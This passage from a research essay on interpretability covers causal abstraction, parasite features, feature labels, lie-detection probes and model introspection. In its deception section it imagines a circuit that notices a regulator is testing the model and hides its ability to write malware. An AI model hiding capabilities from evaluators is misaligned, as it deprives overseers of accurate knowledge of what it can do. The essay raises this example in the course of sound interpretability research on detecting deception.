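- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The original XOR network breaks the second assumption. Without h3, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same hidden activations, so no translation can recover x1 from them. Language models are less likely to lose information this way. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if we ignore computer rounding.

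### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The researchers tested an algorithm that compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. With linear translations, the algorithm fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear translations, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so this apparent evidence disappeared. The most complex translation was more than 80% accurate even on a network with random weights.

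They also used a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, completing sentences with names. This time the algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the names occurred in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear translations matched the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size.

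The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex translation matched the algorithm throughout training and even before it began, while the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's performance. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

For the task with two pairs, the researchers also tried to match the network to an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it. Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation they tested. They suspect that their translations weren't complex enough, since the network seemed to retain the first item. A perfect match may therefore exist even if nobody can learn it.

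### Restricting the translation or testing it on new cases

One remedy is to allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant properties linearly. Without such a reason, researchers have to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do so. The same problem arose with probes, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

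Another remedy is to require the translation to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues tested their translations for the sentence task on names that hadn't appeared in training, and accuracy was low. A translation that works only for names from training probably captures something about those names rather than a general procedure in the model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem with an older dispute about what it is to run a program. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions are trivial because almost any physical system would satisfy them. Others later added requirements about causes and about what would happen in other circumstances. The new theorem suggests that even these requirements aren't enough if the translation is unrestricted.

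Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep a permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if some translation makes the two behave alike under interventions. They reason that anyone who has the translation can control the network through the algorithm's steps. But they hold that not every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict how the network will respond to untested inputs, or behave after further training.

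They give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the sense above. If she has learned a general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, she wasn't using a general ability to recognise sameness to compare the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Researchers used linear translations to locate variables in these models, and the variables helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

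Testing translations on new cases is a better remedy than allowing only linear ones, because it rejects a translation for making wrong predictions rather than for its form. A linear-only rule might exclude a correct translation. But the test's reliability depends on which cases are chosen, and some false matches pass it.

### When a linear translation finds a false match

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear translation can also match a network to steps it doesn't take. In English, "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", but whether the subject is a man or a woman makes no difference. The researchers asked whether they could match a language model to the false rule that a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are".

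Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second makes the model continue with "are" if it is above 0 and "is" if it is below 0. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so the second number is −1 for each. In a normal run, the first number doesn't affect the verb.

| State | Gender number | Verb number | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | is |
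| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | is |
| "The man", patched from "the woman" along the diagonal | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| The same, with the change doubled | 1 | 1 | are |

Patching along the diagonal links the two numbers, so a difference in gender also moves the verb number. A pure rotation of the layer moves the verb number only to the border, but a general linear translation can also stretch the change and move the number across the border. A researcher might then conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

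Sutter and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature, and proved that a linear translation can produce one whenever three conditions hold. One direction has to separate the inputs into two groups, another has to control the output, and the inputs have to be clustered tightly enough. The exact form of the last condition is

gap / spread > (m + s) / 2d

Here s is how far the activations must move along the controlling direction to guarantee a particular output, m is their largest value along it, and the gap is the smallest distance between any of them and that threshold. Along the separating direction, the spread is the widest difference within a group, and d is the margin between the groups. In the table, the spread is 0, so the condition holds easily. The theorem doesn't require the two directions to be related in the network's computation. A similar theorem holds for rotations alone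 under stricter conditions.

The earlier argument about illusions in subspace patching used a direction that was inactive on normal inputs. Parasite features can occur without one, since the network may use both directions for different purposes.

The researchers found the match between gender and verbs in Pythia-1B. They looked for a more plausible match in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. A natural algorithm adds the last digits and carries a 1 if the result exceeds 9. If the model works this way, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" while it adds 27 and 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not found a variable with this effect, but a slightly more flexible linear translation found one that also worked on new sums.

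When the researchers removed the two dimensions that this translation used, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the translation's two dimensions to add, although other parts could have compensated for their loss. The researchers could also use the same separation between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. A real carry would change it only by 10, so this is further evidence against the match.

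Testing on new sums didn't expose the problem, because the two directions are also present in new sums. It helped to check whether the model needs the proposed variable, and whether inputs already lie on the side of the border that matches their usual output. Inputs did lie on the matching side for a real feature, the number of the subject in subject–verb agreement.

### Whether linearity is an assumption about content

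*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each of an algorithm's variables. Researchers also have to assign the variables to parts of the network and have a rule about which assignments to allow. A rule that allows only linear directions seems to be only about vehicles, the states that do the representing. It would treat h2 in the XOR network the same way whether h2 represents "both inputs are on" or "the sum exceeds one".

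But applying the rule requires choosing a property. Nanda and colleagues imagine a unit that stores the square of a distance. The rule would allow an algorithm with a variable for squared distance but might exclude one with a variable for distance, although each can be calculated from the other. An assumption about linearity therefore favours some descriptions of content over others, even though it is neutral between theories of content.

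Geiger and colleagues find it natural to think that if we already know what a system's inputs and outputs mean, a part in between could inherit its content from the variable it implements. For example, if an algorithm's variable records whether two faces have the same expression, and some units play that variable's causal role, those units represent sameness of expression. On this view, a rule that allows more translations between units and variables also allows more claims about what a network represents, so disputes over which translations to allow are partly about content.

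The hypothesis that networks represent things linearly has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, networks encode some properties along directions in their activations. There is good evidence for this, including the directions for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. In the strong form, everything a network computes with lies along such directions.

A counterexample to the strong form comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Geiger and colleagues describe a study in which such networks learned to repeat sequences. The direction of an activation showed which symbol had occurred, and its size showed the position. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an A in first place adds 1 along the "A" direction and an A in second place adds 0.1:

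| A occurs in | Amount of "A" |
|---|---|
| neither place | 0 |
| second place only | 0.1 |
| first place only | 1 |
| both places | 1.1 |

The amount determines exactly where the A's are, but no single cut-off separates the sequences with an A in second place (0.1 and 1.1) from the others (0 and 1), so "A in second place" has no direction of its own. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues thought there was strong evidence that neural networks in general encode some concepts non-linearly.

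How much this matters depends on a paper's goal. A researcher who studies one direction and its effects needs only the weak form, but a project that aims to list all of a model's features and certify that none is dangerous needs the strong form. Such a project must also assume that people can understand what each direction is about, which linearity doesn't guarantee.

### What labels add to a circuit diagram

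Suppose an attribution graph explains why a model answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its arrows lead from "Dallas" through a node labelled "Texas" to "Austin". Most readers would understand the graph at once, but part of their understanding would come from already knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital.

Researchers label a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly, sometimes with a language model's help. To score the label, they check how well it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. If a judge who knows only the label "Texas" correctly sorts 90 out of 100 new passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't, the label's accuracy is 90%.

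Joshi and colleagues classify such a score as evidence of association. It supports the claim that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not the claim that the feature plays the role in the computation that its name suggests. A feature that responded to Texas but had no effect on the answer could get the same 90%. Heap and colleagues found that scores can also be high for models with random weights.

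The work on parasite features suggests a way to make labels more exact. Sutter and colleagues distinguish a feature's input side, the inputs on which it takes each value, from its output side, its effect on what the model does. A label based on passages of text describes only the input side. For h2, the input side is "active when both inputs are on" and the output side is "lowers the output by twice its activation". The false match between gender and verbs would get an excellent score for the label "gender" because its input side is accurate, even though its connection to the output is wrong.

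If we replace the names of the three points in the graph with 1, 2 and 3, the graph still shows how strongly each point influences the next. A reader can still predict that suppressing point 2 will make "Austin" less likely, but not that point 2 will also be active in a question about Houston, or that replacing it with a point labelled "California" might produce "Sacramento". To recover such predictions, researchers would have to run the model on many more prompts and look for a pattern, which is how they originally chose the labels.

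A label is therefore partly a short hypothesis about inputs that don't appear in the graph, and researchers can test it without a theory of content. Researchers who claim that point 2 represents the state of Texas and not the word "Texas" need to say what else this predicts. For example, it might predict that the point responds to a description of the state that never names it.

Labels can also create an appearance of meaning. Joshi and colleagues compare them with the names people give to clusters in topic models, programs that group words and documents by which words tend to occur together. A name can make an arbitrary cluster seem meaningful. Conversely, a model may rely on a structure for which people have no word, and researchers may need to invent one instead of choosing the closest existing label.

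### Beliefs and lie detection

A label such as "Texas" can be useful even if nobody settles exactly what it means. The meaning of "lie" is harder to leave open, because a lie detector has to find something like a belief.

Azaria and Mitchell claimed to have found a belief with their probe, and Burns and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of probe. After Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, Marks and Tegmark went further with new datasets and interventions. A neutral summary of their results is that a direction separates true from false statements on several datasets, and that changing it alters how the model treats a statement. These results go beyond what Azaria and Mitchell had shown, but they don't yet amount to finding a belief.

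In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: if it marks a statement as true, it marks the opposite statement as false.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

According to Williams and colleagues, Herrmann and Levinstein treat these conditions as matters of degree. The better a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

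Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the activations and watching the output. To test the other criteria, they must first match internal states to statements, because a state can be accurate only about something. In practice, they do this by putting a statement in the prompt and reading the activations that follow. But a state that is active after "Paris is in France" might indicate that the statement is true, that most people would accept it, or that similar sentences are common in the training data. All three hold for well-known facts. Popular misconceptions are false but widely accepted and often repeated, so a probe that marks them as true is probably not tracking truth.

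This experiment can narrow down what a state represents without settling what makes any state represent something. Building a lie detector therefore doesn't require a complete theory of representation. But it does require taking a position on whether a state tracks truth or popularity, because a model that repeats a misconception it accepts isn't lying.

Even a good belief detector would miss some deception. People can mislead each other by leaving something out, and an athlete can do it with a feint, without asserting anything false. In the other direction, some ways of withholding information are harmless. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that do so:

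- One notices that a regulator is testing the model and hides its ability to write malware.
- Another withholds the home addresses of public figures.
- A third withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care.

A description of only the withholding would put all three circuits in the same category. Someone deciding which to remove needs to know what each one responds to and what it withholds. That decision is partly ethical, and no description of the network can settle the ethical part, but people can't consider it unless the description includes enough about content.

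The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for such states directly, a project he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is a complete claim, such as "the house is on fire", and an attitude is the stance a system takes towards it. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. His long-term aim is to keep a running record of a system's attitudes.

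A probe that detects "the house is on fire" might respond equally to a belief that the house is on fire and an intention to set it on fire, since they share a proposition. Researchers would have to distinguish them by their effects. For example, the belief should make the model more likely to give a warning, while the intention should make it look for matches. A causal approach therefore suits this part of Chalmers's project well. Identifying the proposition is harder, because researchers would have to find out how a model combines "house" and "fire" into a claim, and existing feature dictionaries don't show this.

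### What a model can report about itself

Meaning is also hard to avoid in the dispute over introspection, or direct access to one's own internal states. Williams and colleagues describe how philosophers and interpretability researchers have taken turns refining the experiments. Early studies measured only how accurately models described themselves. But a model may have inferred the right answer without introspecting, using general facts about language models learned from its training data, much as a person can guess how a friend will behave.

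The philosopher Robert Long proposed experiments that would control for this. Binder and colleagues later counted a model as having privileged access if it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. Since the second model was trained on evidence of that behaviour, the first model's advantage might come from access to its own internal states.

Lindsey's experiments with inserted concepts raise the problem of meaning more directly. As Lederman and Mahowald objected, noticing a change is different from having access to what the change is about.

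Researchers can describe a model noticing an inserted pattern without knowing what the pattern means. They can say that changing the activations makes the model more likely to report a change. To test whether the model has access to what the pattern is about, they have to mark its answer right or wrong, which they can do only if the pattern has content. If they insert a pattern labelled "ocean" and the model reports thinking about waves, its introspection might have failed or the label might be slightly wrong. Even the answer "ocean" wouldn't show that the model has access to its own state, because the pattern could simply make it more likely to say that word.

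The distinction also matters in practice. A model that can only detect a disturbance might alert its developers to tampering, but its reports would be much less useful for finding out what it was planning.

### Where an explanation can be neutral

Neutrality is easiest to defend when the goal is only to predict the effect of changing a particular part of a network. Someone can know that setting h2 to 0 raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 without knowing what h2 represents. Geiger and colleagues think it is hard to ask for more than such a causal account when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. By this standard, even the parasite feature for addition is useful, since it changes answers by the intended amount.

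They add that people almost never want only this. People also want to know what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, and for that it matters whether an explanation describes the steps the model itself takes. But a better causal explanation might meet this demand too, without any added claim about meaning.

Claims about error are harder to make neutrally. Anyone who says that h2 misrepresents the input (2, 0) has to prefer reading it as "both inputs are on", although "the sum exceeds one" fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about internal states in general. Whenever a network departs from a simple algorithm, a more complicated algorithm could include the departure and leave no error. Calling the departure a misrepresentation seems to require a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, perhaps that it predicts more in new situations, or that the larger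 system treats the departure as something to correct.

An engineer who wants to repair the XOR network has such a reason, because the task was to detect when exactly one input is on. But then the engineer's explanation isn't neutral about meaning.

On Frances Egan's deflationary view, content is only a gloss, so choosing between these descriptions reveals nothing about the network. If she is right, a paper that stays neutral about meaning leaves out nothing that further research could find. Azaria and Mitchell's critics were still right to ask whether the model used the information, because that question is about causes.

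The view is plausible for h2, where we know every number and still disagree about the description. It is harder to accept for lie detection. Two teams could agree on every causal fact about a model but disagree about whether it had lied, because one described an internal state as "this is true" and the other as "people will accept this". A deflationist can reply that the descriptions imply different results for popular misconceptions, so the teams probably don't agree on every causal fact. If the teams still disagreed after all such experiments, the deflationist would say they disagreed about how to use the word "lie". Someone who thinks content is a further fact would say one team was wrong, but would have to explain how anyone could find out which.
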